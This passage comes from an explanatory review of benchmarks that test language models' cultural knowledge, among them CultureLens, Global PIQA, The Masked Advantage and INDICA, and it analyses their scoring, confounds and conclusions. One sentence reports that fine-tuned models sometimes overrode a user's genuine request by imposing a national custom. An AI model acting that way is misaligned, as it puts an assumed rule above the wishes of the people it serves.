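DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another language model, extracted the norms from the Cultural Atlas and wrote the scenarios, false norms and answer options. Three people rated 200 of the 9,261 records highly, with an average of 4.79 out of 5 for how well the scenario reflected the norm. As with NormAd-ETI, this shows that the items are faithful to the Cultural Atlas, but not that people in each country would agree with them.

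### Why the scores start so high

When the prompt named no country, the models couldn't have been using knowledge of Indonesia, but they still chose the documented behaviour 70% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Part of the explanation must be that many norms hold in many countries. Even outside the English-speaking countries, the models' free-form advice matched the local norm in 38% to 50% of cases before the prompt specified the country.

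The options may also contain clues to the correct answer. The wrong option is based on the reverse of a real custom, and that reverse is sometimes implausible in any country. For example, one norm from Myanmar is that people should be especially conscious of their behaviour around elders, and it is hard to think of a country with the opposite rule. In other scenarios, the more restrained option may look like the right answer to any question about etiquette.

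Gemma's results make it likely that seeing the options helped. When no country was named, its own advice was fully aligned in only 40% of scenarios, but it chose the documented behaviour in 78%. Some of the other advice was vague enough to fit either option, but this probably does not explain the whole difference. Showing models the two options without the situation would be a simple way to measure how much the wording reveals the answer.

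Gemma's accuracy was 84% with the country named and 78% without it, so the 84% can't be taken as the share of these norms it has learned. Naming the country reduced Llama's errors by about a fifth, Gemma's by about a quarter and Qwen's by nearly half.

Guessing also affects the comparison between choice and advice. Arif and colleagues conclude that models choose the documented behaviour far more often than they produce it, and with only the country given, the difference is 13 to 21 points. But luck helps much more with two options than with free advice. The usual correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random. If its accuracy is $p$, the share of answers it knows is then

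$$k = 2p - 1$$

For the country-only prompt, this correction gives 51% for Llama, 67% for Gemma and 75% for Qwen. Their free-form advice was aligned in 58%, 63% and 75% of cases, so on average the difference disappears. The correction is crude, because the models weren't guessing at random and their advice can also be right by luck. Still, it shows that the raw difference is a poor measure of how much knowledge the models fail to use.

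The judges also scored free advice more strictly than people did. Three people labelled a sample of 65 replies, and 59% of their labels were "aligned", compared with about 49% of the judges' labels. People and judges agreed on about 86% of the labels, and the judges were usually stricter when they disagreed.

Strict scoring matters because much of the free-form advice was incomplete rather than wrong. Arif and colleagues read 60 partially aligned replies to prompts that named only the country. In 36 of them, the advice was accurate about the country but left out the custom in question, and in 14 it mentioned the custom as one possibility among several. When asked how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend, Gemma listed thermal baths, museums and walks, but the documented norm is that free time revolves around family. Gemma put visiting relatives first when the prompt also included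 a value that pointed to family, so it could produce the expected answer when the prompt indicated which aspect of the situation mattered.

A traveller might be quite happy with the thermal baths, but someone planning a dinner party gets little cultural help from sound general advice that omits the one custom the guests care about. For that user, the relevant score is the one for open-ended advice, even if the model would have chosen correctly from a list.

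### When the model has to notice the problem

Multi-turn conversations can test separately whether a model notices a problem and whether it knows the relevant fact, without giving it answer options. In *SocialCC*, Wu, Lian and colleagues (2025) had one model play a character who proposes something unsuitable, such as a meeting with a Dutch colleague on 27 April, a national holiday in the Netherlands. They first recorded whether the model under test noticed the problem unprompted. The character then asked about the problem, and they recorded whether the model knew the relevant fact.

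GPT-4o noticed the problem in 45% of the conversations and knew the fact in 61%, so it failed to use some of its knowledge. GPT-4.1 noticed the problem in 69% and knew the fact in 58%. A model can notice a problem without knowing the relevant fact, because it may avoid the same thing for a different reason. One model avoided taking chrysanthemums to a Dutch patient because it associated them with death in China. They are also mourning flowers in the Netherlands, so the model behaved correctly, but this doesn't show that it knew the Dutch custom.

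*CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including some much newer ones, on requests for practical help. Simulated users from ten East and Southeast Asian countries revealed their circumstances gradually, and the models had to work out which customs mattered. The models avoided every listed taboo and safety problem in 68% to 91% of the conversations, and GPT-5.4 did best. This is encouraging, but avoiding a taboo is a lower standard than doing what people expect. GPT-5 mini both played the users and judged the results. The study had no matching test of recognition, so its scores can't show whether newer models have a smaller gap between knowing a norm and following it.

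### The Anglophone default

The Anglophone default seen in ratings also appears in the free-form advice models give in CultureLens, especially when the prompt doesn't name a country. Without a country, the advice was aligned 22 to 26 points more often for Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States than for the other 70 countries. Naming the country reduced the difference to between 7 and 9 points.

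Arif and colleagues read 45 replies that conflicted with the local norm in response to prompts that named no country. Nearly all of them recommended the manners of an English-speaking office, such as a man offering his hand first, colleagues using first names, someone filling a silence in a meeting, and treating a 15-minute delay as unprofessional.

The direction of the difference is convincing, but the source of the norms may exaggerate its size. The norms come from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian guide whose editors have good reason to include customs that would surprise an Australian. Advice based on English-speaking manners would fit those customs badly, even if many of the country's other customs were similar to English-speaking ones.

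Measurements inside the models also point to an American starting point. Before a model starts its answer, it turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, its internal state. Arif and colleagues measured how much this state changed when the prompt named each country. In all three models, naming the United States changed it least. The more a country's name changed the state, the more naming that country tended to improve the alignment of the advice, with correlations between .49 and .65. These are only correlations, but they fit the idea that a model's internal state when no country is named is already close to its state when the United States is named.

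A model's default advice can even lead it to reject correct information. When a prompt correctly described the Samoan norm of pointing with the chin but did not name Samoa, Gemma answered that it was a trick question and that people point with a finger. When the prompt named Samoa, Gemma accepted the norm. For countries outside the English-speaking group, the model followed a true norm that conflicted with its default advice in 61% to 67% of cases when the prompt did not name the country, and in 88% to 92% when it did. Naming the country therefore helps when a user describes a local custom.

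### False norms and overridden knowledge

Naming the country also makes some models more likely to follow false norms. For example, a prompt named Indonesia and falsely stated that people there open gifts immediately, when the correct advice was to set the gift aside. Across all countries, false norms of this kind reduced the rate of aligned advice to 17.6% for Llama, 16.2% for Gemma and 42.9% for Qwen, even though the correct option was available. Removing the country's name from these prompts raised Llama's and Gemma's rates by about ten percentage points but hardly changed Qwen's.

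Following a stated norm can be reasonable, since a user who writes that guests at a party like to see their presents opened may be describing that party correctly. In 12 of the 15 replies the team examined, Qwen treated the false norm as a condition set by the prompt, and in some it also mentioned the usual practice. Llama mostly presented the false norm as a fact about the country. When asked about Sweden, it first said that declining a second helping was polite, but after reading the false norm it said this was impolite there.

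Such a reversal suggests that the model had the knowledge but did not use it. Processing the false norm may instead have disrupted the model's information about Sweden, making it unavailable by the time the answer began. To find out which explanation was right, Arif and colleagues intervened while the models were running.

Llama and Gemma use a process called attention to draw on earlier words in the prompt as they produce each word of an answer. The team left the false norm in the prompt but stopped the models from drawing directly on its words when answering. The models could still use the country's name, the situation and the question. If the false norm had erased what they knew about the country, this change would not have restored the correct advice. If it had only overridden that knowledge, the correct advice should have returned in cases where the models had known the real norm, with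 little improvement elsewhere.

The team therefore split the scenarios by whether a model had answered them correctly when given only the country. The table shows the percentage of aligned advice in each group. Qwen's design did not allow the same intervention, so the team replaced the model's internal representation of the false norm with an average taken from the situation text.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
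|---|---|---|---|
| Correct from the country alone, false norm readable | 25.5 | 17.6 | 53.3 |
| Correct from the country alone, false norm blocked or erased | 88.9 | 85.7 | 93.4 |
| Incorrect from the country alone, false norm readable | 7.3 | 7.0 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect from the country alone, false norm blocked or erased | 13.9 | 25.8 | 22.9 |

The model went back to giving the correct advice in most of the cases where it had known it, and improved much less in the others. Blocking an equally long piece of the situation did not have this effect. The result resembles someone who knows that Indonesian hosts wait but reads the opposite in a guidebook and follows the book. If the line is covered up, the person gives the right advice again, which they could not do if they had never known the custom or had forgotten it on reading the line.

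Blocking the false norm is close to deleting it, so the models returned to roughly their earlier performance, as expected. The experiment still rules out lasting damage to the information about the country. It also shows in which layers, the successive stages of a model's processing, the false norm takes effect. Blocking it in four of Llama's 32 layers recovered 73% of the effect of blocking it in all of them, and blocking it in six of Gemma's 48 layers recovered 86%. Blocking it in later layers did not help.

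Because the models have the knowledge, their advice depends heavily on how a false norm is presented. Qwen gave aligned advice in 48% of cases when a false norm came without a source, in 86% when the prompt attributed it to hearsay, and in 91% when the user expressed doubt about it. When the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs, the figure fell to 5%, about as low as for the other two models. This is worrying for systems that search the web before they answer, because a mistaken travel page looks much like a guide to local customs.

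Training can change how a model treats these claims. Arif and colleagues fine-tuned the models on good advice for prompts that named only the country. This improved their advice on such prompts by 4.5 to 11.8 points for countries in the training set, but made them even more likely to follow false norms. The researchers then trained another version that also learned from prompts with values, true norms and false norms, and was taught to correct the false ones. That version gave aligned advice in 85% to 93% of cases with a false norm, and did just as well for eight countries not in the training data.

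The training had two drawbacks. Aligned advice after a true norm fell by five to seven points compared with the untrained models, and the models became less likely to follow a genuine request from someone in the scenario. For example, if a guest in Jakarta asks the host to open a present, a trained model might tell the host that Indonesians don't do that.

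## Telling weak language ability from missing cultural knowledge

Asking questions in a culture's own language can raise or lower a model's score. Persian prompts helped the larger models to follow taarof, while GPT-4 did much worse on BLEnD's questions about Ethiopia in Amharic than in English. A model that answers wrongly in Amharic may not know how Ethiopians live, or it may know but misread the question. It needs more text about Ethiopia, in any language, in the first case and more training in Amharic in the second, but a single score doesn't show which case applies.

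Researchers can separate weak language ability from missing cultural knowledge with a two-by-two design that crosses a question's content with its language. The content is either local, such as what people eat at an Ethiopian wedding, or general, such as which of four objects would float. The language is either the local one or English. The table gives invented percentage scores for two models on all four combinations.

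| Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| General, in English | 90 | 90 |
| General, in Amharic | 60 | 88 |
| About Ethiopia, in English | 85 | 57 |
| About Ethiopia, in Amharic | 55 | 55 |

Both models get 55% of the Amharic questions about Ethiopia right. Model A scores 30 points lower in Amharic than in English on every topic, so its problem is the language. Model B does almost as well in Amharic as in English but does badly on questions about Ethiopia in both, which suggests that it lacks the knowledge. The conclusion about Model B is less certain, because the questions about Ethiopia may be harder than the general ones. Having some Ethiopians answer them would help check this.

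### Everyday questions in 141 language varieties

*Global PIQA* (2025) applies most of this design to far more languages than BLEnD does. Over 350 researchers from more than 65 countries built the benchmark, which has two parts.

The non-parallel split has different questions for each language, with 100 items in each of 136 language varieties. Native speakers wrote nearly all the items without help from a language model. Each item has one right and one wrong answer, and an average native speaker should know which is right. Topics include saunas in Finland, bicycle repair in the Netherlands and military service in South Korea.

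One of the organisers marked 59.9% of these items as culturally specific. An item qualified if it used a word that doesn't translate well into English, described a local holiday or tradition, or had an answer that probably varies by region. This definition is generous, and *Global PIQA* acknowledges that a reader can often work out the answer from context without knowing the dish or custom. The share of culturally specific items ranges from 3% for Canadian French to 100% for Amharic, so scores in different languages may measure quite different things.

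The parallel split has the same 103 questions in 131 language varieties. Two native English speakers wrote the questions, which cover objects, space, time and counting and include as little local culture as possible. Gemini models translated the questions, and native speakers corrected the translations. The questions were still hard to keep neutral. Urhobo, a Nigerian language, has colour words only for red, white and black, so the translator had to borrow words for blue and yellow. The team dropped a question about melting and dissolving sugar because at least 25 of the varieties use one verb for both.

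Together, the splits cover three of the four combinations, leaving out local questions in English. The project produced English versions of the local items, but only so that outsiders could read them, and the published scores are for the originals.

The current scores are for models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some closed models average over 90% on both splits. The best downloadable model, Gemma 4 31B, averages 82.4% on the parallel split and 84.9% on the non-parallel one.

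On the parallel split, Gemma 4 31B scored 88.1% for European languages and 60.5% for Sub-Saharan African ones. The questions are the same in every language and involve hardly any local culture, so the gap of nearly 28 points mainly reflects weaker ability in the African languages. Someone who saw only the two averages could easily mistake it for a lack of knowledge about Africa.

A regional average also combines languages that have little in common. The benchmark lists the best model score for each language. On the parallel split, these scores average 95% for twelve of the sixteen Sub-Saharan languages, but 49% for the other four (Ekpeye, Idoma, Isoko and Urhobo, all from Nigeria). Amharic is in the first group, with 98%, so poor reading of Amharic is no longer a good explanation when the best models make mistakes about Ethiopia. Writing an answer in Amharic may still be harder for them than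 choosing one.

The best model score for Amharic on the non-parallel split is 93%, close to the human average of 95%, which comes from fifteen people who took the test in other languages. This doesn't show that models know Ethiopian life as well as Ethiopians do, because choosing an answer is much easier than producing one, as the results for BLEnD's two formats showed.

### Lingala and Ekpeye

Comparing a language's scores on the two splits should help show whether a model struggles with the language or with the local content. The best score for Lingala, a language of Central Africa, falls from 92% on the parallel split to 72% on the non-parallel one, while the best score for Ekpeye, from southern Nigeria, rises from 33% to 65%. *Global PIQA* interprets the fall for Lingala as a sign that models' cultural knowledge is weaker than their command of the language.

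The raw scores aren't directly comparable, though, because the parallel questions have four options and the non-parallel ones have two, so guessing earns 25% on the first and 50% on the second. For a score $p$ and a chance level $c$, the usual correction for guessing is

$$a = \frac{p - c}{1 - c}$$

The next table applies this correction to Lingala, Ekpeye and one of the other Nigerian languages, Isoko. All figures are percentages.

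| Language | Parallel, raw | Non-parallel, raw | Parallel, corrected | Non-parallel, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingala | 92 | 72 | 89 | 44 |
| Ekpeye | 33 | 65 | 11 | 30 |
| Isoko | 60 | 96 | 47 | 92 |

The fall for Lingala grows from 20 points to 45, while the rise for Ekpeye shrinks from 32 points to 19.

With only about 100 questions per split, luck also matters. The 95% margin of error for a raw score is roughly

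$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of questions. This is about nine points either way for Lingala's 72%. The correction for two options doubles the margin, because it divides everything by 0.5. Lingala's corrected fall is then 45 points, give or take 19, so it is clearly more than luck. Ekpeye's corrected rise is 19 points, give or take 22, so it could be nothing at all. (The benchmark's list of languages gives 32% and 70% for Ekpeye, and with those scores the rise would exceed the margin.)

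These calculations still overstate the models' ability, because the best of many scores is likely to be partly luck. *Global PIQA* reports that six closed models scored between 18% and 33% on the parallel questions in Ekpeye, with an average of 26%, which is about what guessing would score. Gemini's translations into Ekpeye also needed heavy correction. Native speakers changed an average of 274 characters per question, compared with 25 across all languages. The models can barely read Ekpeye, so the non-parallel score for the language is very weak evidence of what they know about Ekpeye life.

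The rise in Isoko scores from general to local questions is harder to explain, because it is far too large to be luck. The local questions, only 40% of which are culturally specific, are probably easier than the general ones. They were written independently of the other languages' questions, so nothing kept the difficulty equal. It seems unlikely that a model understands Isoko life much better than it understands the language.

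The same problem makes the Lingala result less clear than it looks. Many of its local questions are about rural life, such as preparing cassava, cooking termites and travelling by river, and 53 of the 100 are culturally specific. If the best model had answered all the other 47 correctly, it would have got only 25 of the 53 right, no better than guessing. But context gives away the answers to many culturally specific items, so the model probably missed some of the ordinary ones too. Unfamiliar customs may well explain part of the fall, and harder wording or faulty questions the rest. None of the fifteen people who took the test took it in Lingala, so there is no human score for comparison.

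### Asking about a place in its own language

In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use their knowledge of a place more easily when the question is in the local language. They tested all four combinations on 79 models, in English and 13 other languages, from Chinese and French to Nepali and Telugu.

The general questions were 2,058 exam-style questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual benchmark, that its annotators had marked as free of local culture. The local questions came mostly from regional exams and covered history, law, traditions and similar topics. Chinese, Hindi and Korean had 1,000 each, but Japanese had only 73. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the local questions into English, and native speakers removed poor translations and any questions that didn't need local knowledge.

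The general and local questions differ in difficulty, so Zhang and colleagues used a model from educational testing called item response theory. It gives the probability of a correct answer as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $b$ is the difficulty of the question, which they assumed to be the same in both languages. The ability $\theta$ has a separate value for each model on each of the four combinations. Three differences in ability then follow:

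$$G = \theta_{\text{general, local language}} - \theta_{\text{general, English}}$$

$$L = \theta_{\text{local, local language}} - \theta_{\text{local, English}}$$

$$K = L - G$$

$G$ is the effect of switching from English to the local language on general questions, and $L$ is the same effect on local questions. If $K$ is positive, the model does better on local questions in the local language than its results on general questions would predict.

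Suppose a model's score on general questions falls from 80% in English to 65% in the local language, and its score on local questions falls from 60% to 55%. If the questions within each set are equally difficult, a difference in ability is a difference in log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The change in ability is then −0.77 on general questions ($G$) and −0.20 on local questions ($L$), so $K = L - G$ is about 0.56. The model still does better in English on both sets, but switching to the local language lowers its performance much less on local questions than on general ones. Zhang and colleagues call this a masked advantage, because the model's weaker command of the language hides it.

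In their results, $G$ was never positive and averaged −0.79, which means that a model that scored 75% in English would score about 58% in the local language on equally difficult questions. The sign of $L$ varied, while $K$ was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language. The table groups the averages by how much digital text and data the languages have, from least to most.

| Languages | $G$ | $L$ | $K$ |
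|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | 0.22 | 0.77 |

Models do better in languages with more text, so $G$ moves towards zero down the table. $K$ shows no clear trend. The four closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had some of the smallest language penalties, and in most cases they did better on local questions when asked in the local language. This would explain why local-language prompts raised scores on BLEnD mainly for well-resourced languages, and it is consistent with the modest gains from such prompts in the survey of everyday norms.

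A model's training also affects its results. Chinese models had an average $K$ of 1.44 in Chinese, compared with 0.74 for the others. Five models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic all did better on local questions in that language than in English. But only the Greek and Polish models had a higher $K$ than general-purpose models, so the Persian and Arabic training may mainly have improved the models' command of the language.

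### How far the masked advantage goes

Zhang and colleagues conclude that weaker results in a local language come largely from limited ability in that language rather than missing cultural knowledge. This is a reasonable explanation of why a model does worse in Nepali than in English on the same questions about Nepal. It doesn't explain why a model might do badly on Nepal in both languages, because $K$ does not measure how much a model knows. In the invented example, $K$ measured in percentage points would be zero for both Model A and Model B, although one knows a good deal about Ethiopia and the other seems to know little.

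The item response model can't fill this gap. The general and local sets share no questions, so language models may do worse on the local set because they know less or because its questions are harder. The method avoids this problem only when it compares two languages on the same questions.

The direction of translation may also have raised $K$. The general questions were written in English and translated into the other languages, while the local questions were written in the local language and translated into English. If translation makes a question even slightly harder, $G$ becomes too low and $L$ too high, and both errors increase $K$. The same happens if models saw some of the original questions during training. The native speakers' checks would catch mistranslations, but not these effects. Such a bias would affect every language, so the 98% is weaker evidence than it seems. Adding general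 questions written in the local languages would be a good test for this bias.

Finally, these are multiple-choice questions from exams, and knowing a country's history or law is different from knowing its manners, such as when to open a present. Models did better in the role-plays about taarof when prompted in Persian, which suggests that something similar can happen with manners, but that study had no general questions in Persian for comparison.

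### Why English can still give better results

Tonga and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They had GPT-4o write if-then statements about what follows from a person's actions in everyday life in China, Egypt, Japan, Indonesia and England. They linked these statements into chains, such as the steps from a marriage proposal to a wedding, to form what they call a cultural commonsense knowledge graph. For every country except England, they built one graph in English and one in the national language.

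Two native speakers per country then judged samples from the graphs. They decided whether each statement was correct, whether it was specific to the country, and whether each chain was coherent. The table shows the percentage of positive judgements, with English first and the national language second.

| Country | Correct | Specific to the country | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 86.9 / 85.2 | 80.8 / 59.1 | 70.2 / 59.9 |
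| Egypt | 89.2 / 82.8 | 56.9 / 13.4 | 96.1 / 89.9 |
| Japan | 88.3 / 83.4 | 72.7 / 55.9 | 42.9 / 63.9 |
| Indonesia | 81.0 / 70.7 | 40.0 / 42.1 | 72.2 / 73.9 |

Models did better in English on most measures, though the Japanese chains were much more coherent in Japanese. Tonga and colleagues conclude that models still represent cultural commonsense best through English.

Most of the apparent conflict with *The Masked Advantage* arises because the studies make different comparisons. The graphs compare English and the national language on local content only, so the result corresponds to $L$, which combines the effect of language ability with any advantage in using local knowledge. $L$ was also close to zero or negative for most languages in Zhang and colleagues' study. A model can produce better work about Indonesia in English and still have a positive $K$ if its weaker Indonesian lowers quality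 more than the local-knowledge advantage raises it. This loss is probably larger for the graphs, because writing long chains of statements requires more language ability than picking an option.

Chinese fits this explanation less well, because its average $L$ was clearly positive (0.48), yet the English graph was better on all three measures. This may be partly because GPT-4o is an older model. The graphs may also favour knowledge that is more common in English. English texts about China or Egypt are often written for foreigners and describe what is unusual there. This would fit the Arabic graph, in which 83% of the statements were correct but only 13% were specific to Egypt. Some of the other statements may have described customs that Egyptians share with their neighbours, which are still local knowledge.

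In a further experiment, the Indonesian and Arabic graphs helped smaller models answer questions slightly more than the English ones did, although the native speakers had mostly rated the English graphs higher. Tonga and colleagues gave the models statements from the graphs as background for multiple-choice questions about Indonesia and the Arab world. Indonesian statements raised accuracy by an average of 1.0 point and English ones by 0.8. On the Arab questions, Arabic statements raised accuracy by 0.4 points, while English ones lowered it by 0.7. When the smaller models wrote stories, however, the graphs generally helped more in English.

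An earlier comparison, *Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025), asked eight models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, about the wars, leaders, monuments and national parks of nine countries. These models, too, often did better in English than in the country's main language. This is again a result about $L$, and the study included no general questions to show how much of it came from language ability. Tanwar and colleagues also took their lists from English Wikipedia and translated the questions from English, so any effect of translation would have favoured English.

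Global PIQA already has most of the material for a fairer test. Researchers could give the English versions of its Lingala questions to the model that scored 72% on the originals. If the model still missed about 28 of the 100, the likely causes would be missing knowledge or faulty questions, since poor Lingala could hardly be the reason. If it scored in the nineties, most of its original mistakes would have come from poor Lingala.

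## Whether the scores measure cultural competence

If a model answered all of BLEnD's questions about Ethiopia correctly in Amharic, weak language ability would no longer be an issue, but the model might still not be culturally competent. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) describes competence as the ability to respond differently where cultures differ and to know when doing so is appropriate. It distinguishes this from coverage, which is how many cultures a system knows about and in how much detail.

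The percentage of correct answers on a list of customs mainly measures how many of those customs a model knows, and it may not measure even that well. A country can contain several cultures, the recorded customs may be stereotypes, scores may change with the question format, and many questions may have little to do with culture.

### Five regions of India

Most benchmarks treat each country as a single culture. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with INDICA, a set of questions about everyday life in the north, south, east, west and centre of India. They wrote 611 questions with help from GPT-4, on subjects such as gifts, festivals, food and traffic. Five people from each region, who had all lived there for most of their lives, answered every question.

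A region had a gold answer to a question if at least four of its five participants gave answers with the same meaning. The benchmark consists of the 515 questions for which at least one region had a gold answer. All five regions had one for only 132 of these questions, and all five gave the same answer on 52 of the 132 (39.4%). Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that cultural commonsense in India is mostly regional rather than national.

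The 39.4% is easy to misread because the paper's abstract gives it as a share of the questions without mentioning that it covers only 132 of them. On the other 383 questions, at least one region had no agreed answer to compare. People from the same region also often disagreed with each other. Across 611 questions and five regions, the five-person panels agreed in 1,630 of 3,055 cases, or 53%. By this standard, much everyday knowledge isn't regional either. It may be specific to a state, a religion or a family, or the question may have several good answers.

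Strict matching makes the regions look more different than they are. On which fabrics are auspicious for celebrations, the North's answer was silk and the South's was silk and cotton, which counted as disagreement. Jewellery and bangles also counted as different answers about gifts for new parents. The 39.4% includes only questions on which all five regions agreed, so one dissenting region affects it as much as five different answers would. Pairs of regions agreed on between 60.1% of questions (South and East) and 68.3% (North and Central). Some differences are certainly real, though. For games at harvest festivals, the South's answer was jallikattu, a bull-taming contest, and the Central region's was kite flying.

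Chance alone can't explain the disagreement, even with only five people per region. Suppose that in every region 80% of people would give one answer and 20% another, so the regions do not differ. All five panels would then reach a consensus about 23% of the time, and in 96% of those cases they would all settle on the same answer. The main effect of small panels is that they often fail to reach a consensus, and the 39.4% figure already excludes questions where that happened.

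Who the participants were matters more. They came from Prolific, so they were probably more urban and more comfortable in English than most Indians. Jallikattu is a Tamil tradition, and so is Pongal, which southern participants named alongside Diwali as a time for discounts. The region also includes Kerala, Karnataka and other states with their own languages and festivals. If most of the southern participants were Tamil, some of the "South Indian" answers describe only Tamil Nadu.

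A defender of national benchmarks could accept all this and still point out that INDICA has no participants from other countries. A country is a useful unit if people within it agree more than people in different countries do. Pairs of Indian regions agree on about two-thirds of the questions where both have an answer. If they agreed with Kenya or Poland on only a quarter, a score for India would still carry a lot of information, although, like any average, it may not describe any particular person or group.

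### What "fully correct" means in INDICA

Madhusudan and colleagues also tested eight models on the 1,630 regional answers, with questions such as "In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?" Each model answered every question 30 times. Gemini 3 Flash judged the replies and gave full credit only if a reply had no significant omissions or additions. It gave half credit if the reply had the core of the answer but left out details or added extra ones.

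| Model | Wrong | Partly correct | Fully correct | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 17.8 | 61.3 | 20.9 | 51.6 |
| Grok-4 Fast | 14.5 | 65.8 | 19.6 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.8 | 67.6 | 18.6 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.6 | 64.2 | 18.2 | 50.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 15.4 | 68.4 | 16.2 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.8 | 69.3 | 14.9 | 49.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.6 | 75.3 | 14.1 | 51.7 |
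| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.3 | 75.3 | 13.4 | 51.1 |

The models were fully correct only 13% to 21% of the time, which the paper presents as a critical gap. But they were plainly wrong only 11% to 18% of the time, and most of their replies fell in between. One question asked which colours people in West India avoid. The gold answer was black on auspicious holidays, and the models added remarks about new moons, mourning and particular weekdays. Some of these additions may be false, but others may be true customs that five people typing short answers did not mention. A low rate of fully correct answers could therefore mean that a model knows little about the region, or only that it gives more detail than the gold answer.

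The table gives some support to the second possibility. Qwen3-VL had the most fully correct replies and the most wrong ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had the fewest of both. This would be expected if some models give one short answer and others list everything that might apply. The ranking therefore depends on how many points a partly correct answer earns. Claude would rank first of the eight models if partly correct answers earned 0.7 points instead of 0.5, and in the lower half if they earned 0.3.

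The model used as the judge was also one of the models tested, but it rated fewer of its own replies fully correct than any other model's, so there is no sign of bias towards its own replies. Human annotators agreed with its ratings on 80% to 90% of a sample of 100 replies.

The models did about equally well on all five regions when a question named the region. To see which regions they favoured when none was named, the team took 79 questions on which at least three regions had different answers, removed the region and offered the regional answers as options. A model with no preference would pick each region's answer about 20% of the time. All eight models favoured Central India (25% to 29%) and North India (22% to 26%), and they picked West India's answers 13% to 18% of the time.

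The models' choices look like an Indian version of the Anglophone default, but they could also be sensible guesses. A model asked about India in general could reasonably give the answer most Indians would give, and the 20% benchmark treats the five regions as equal whatever their populations. The paper doesn't compare the models' choices with population shares, so it can't distinguish regional bias from sensible guessing.

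### Facts and stereotypes

Zhou and colleagues have a more basic objection, which would remain even if every Indian district had its own gold answers. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People create culture by interacting with one another. What a behaviour means depends on who is doing it, to whom and when.
2. Some behaviours reveal membership of a group. In the American Midwest, for example, people call fizzy drinks "pop". Once other people notice this, "Midwesterners say pop" becomes a second piece of cultural knowledge, which belongs to the people who noticed.
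3. Written statements of the form "in this group, people do that" are of this second kind. They record what a writer found worth saying about a group, so they leave out everything that nobody comments on.
4. The linguist William Labov called a way of speaking a stereotype when people openly talk about it. In this sense, a dataset drawn from such statements is mainly a collection of stereotypes.
5. A benchmark that takes its gold answers from such a dataset rewards models for repeating stereotypes.

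Zhou and colleagues argue for the first four steps, and the fifth applies their conclusion to tests. The key term, "stereotype", here means an association that people remark on. It can be true, as with "pop", and need not be insulting. Zhou and colleagues say they aren't dismissing these datasets, because a remark about a group usually has some connection with how its members behave. But that connection can go out of date. Pittsburgh's reputation for unpretentious, hospitable people who love sport comes from its days as an industrial city of working-class immigrants, but many of its residents now work in health care or universities.

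The third step fits NormAd-ETI and CultureLens well, since both take their norms from the Cultural Atlas, whose editors choose what will surprise a visitor. It fits BLEnD poorly, because residents supplied its answers and GPT-4 often lost points by repeating stereotypes. The argument is therefore a good reason to prefer residents' answers to descriptions written for outsiders, but it doesn't show that every test of cultural facts rewards stereotypes.

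BLEnD's method has a different drawback. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that moving a question from one country to another introduces distortions. BLEnD also includes only questions that make sense in all sixteen places. This makes the comparison fairer, but a custom found in only one place will rarely come up.

The first step of the argument is harder to answer, because it applies to true facts as well. Zhou and colleagues cite an exchange between two Latina students from rival gangs at an American high school. One asks in Spanish what the other is looking at, and the other tells her not to even try Spanish, because hers isn't that good. The first girl is using Spanish to present herself as Mexican, and the second denies her the right to. Many Mexican Americans do speak Spanish, and a benchmark could easily ask about it, but knowing this doesn't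 explain the quarrel, and no list of facts would tell a model what to say next.

Role-plays such as those in TaarofBench come closer to testing cultural competence, since the right reply depends on who is speaking and what has just happened. But it isn't obvious that an assistant should behave as a member of the culture would. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an AI-generated podcast that mentions the old films "your grandma might watch" to build rapport with listeners. People can build rapport this way because they draw on their own memories, which a language model doesn't have.

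### Localisation and the case for testing facts

Zhou and colleagues think that full cultural competence is a long way off, and they suggest that most current work pursue the more modest goal of localisation, which means adapting a particular product to a particular group of users. Companies were able to adapt software for other countries long before machine translation worked well, because each program contained a limited amount of text and had a known audience.

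A developer who localises a system has to say what it is for and who will use it. A recipe app could suggest substitutes for ingredients that are hard to find locally. For a health care chatbot, users' medical knowledge may matter more than their nationality, and asking patients about their customs may be safer than assuming them. Defining the purpose and users also helps with the problem INDICA raises, because a developer building a product for pilgrims in Tamil Nadu doesn't need to decide whether India is one culture or five.

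Localisation still requires facts. One of the paper's examples is a web agent that must not buy food forbidden by the user's religion. The agent needs information about the dietary rule, and a multiple-choice question is an easy way to test whether it has that information. The best argument for fact-based benchmarks is that they test a minimum requirement. A model that fails questions about a custom will probably not respect it reliably, but passing doesn't show that the model will.

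A total score is a crude test of whether a model meets a minimum requirement, because no product needs all the facts. A recipe app, for example, doesn't need a model that knows about a basketball player from Azerbaijan. A developer would learn more from the score on the relevant topic, ideally with questions from the people who will use the product. Even that score can mislead in both directions. A model that doesn't know a user's dietary rules might ask about them, while CultureLens showed that a model that can recite a custom may not mention it when giving open-ended advice.

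### How much the format matters

Many tests of cultural values ask a model for its opinions and compare the answers with surveys. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined how far such results depend on details of the test, using five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

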